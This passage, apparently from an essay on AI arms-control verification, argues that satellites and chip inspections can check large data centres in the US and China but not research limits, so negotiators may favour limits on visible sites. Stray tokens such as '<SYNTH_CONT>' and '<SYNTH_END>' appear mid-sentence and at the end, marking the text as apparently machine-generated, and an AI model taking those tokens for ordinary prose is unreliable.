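The usual reply is to rely on evidence that does not depend on a country's openness. Satellites can detect cooling plants in Inner Mongolia as well as in Texas, and inspectors can count chips in either country. This reply is convincing for large data centres but weak for research, where the evidence would come from interviews and whistleblowers. An American negotiator worried about this asymmetry should therefore prefer limits on large, visible sites to limits on research. China might prefer them too, since foreigners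 would not interview its scientists, but it would have to accept foreign inspectors in its largest data centres.
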